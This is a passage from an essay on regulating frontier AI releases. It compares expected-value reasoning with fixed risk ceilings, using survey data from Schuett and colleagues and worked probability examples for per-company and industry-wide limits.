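Someone who maximises expected value can support a ceiling partly because governments can enforce it. No inspector could check a company's estimate of how much its next model would improve the distant future. Risk is hard to measure too, and the AI Futures Project admits that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are easier to check, though less closely related to the danger.

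Unreliable estimates are another reason for a shared limit. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one. If each acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 49%. A shared limit with independent assessors could prevent some of these mistakes, but not if the assessors miss the same dangers as the companies.

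The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were wary of applying such limits automatically. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions, with an average score of 1.22 on a scale from −2 to 2. But their average score was exactly 0 on whether exceeding a threshold should strictly rule out a release, mainly because current methods of estimating risk are so unreliable. They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a threshold.

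The main expected-value objection to a fixed risk ceiling is that it ignores benefits. Under a 1% ceiling, a company could run a 0.9% risk of extinction for a slightly better video generator, but not a 1.1% risk for a system that would remove a 5% risk from other causes. The least-ruin rule, like expected value, would forbid the first and allow the second.

A limit for each company also lets total risk grow with the number of companies. Six companies that each run a 1% risk a month would together have a 66% chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months, and a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. A single limit for the whole industry would prevent this, although regulators would have to decide how to divide it among companies.

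Other dangerous industries combine a ceiling on risk with cost-benefit analysis, and the surveyed experts broadly supported doing the same for AI. Risks above an upper threshold are unacceptable, and risks below a lower one need no further action. For risks in between, a company must add safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone who maximises expected value could accept most of this, but would require a safeguard only when its benefit exceeds its cost.
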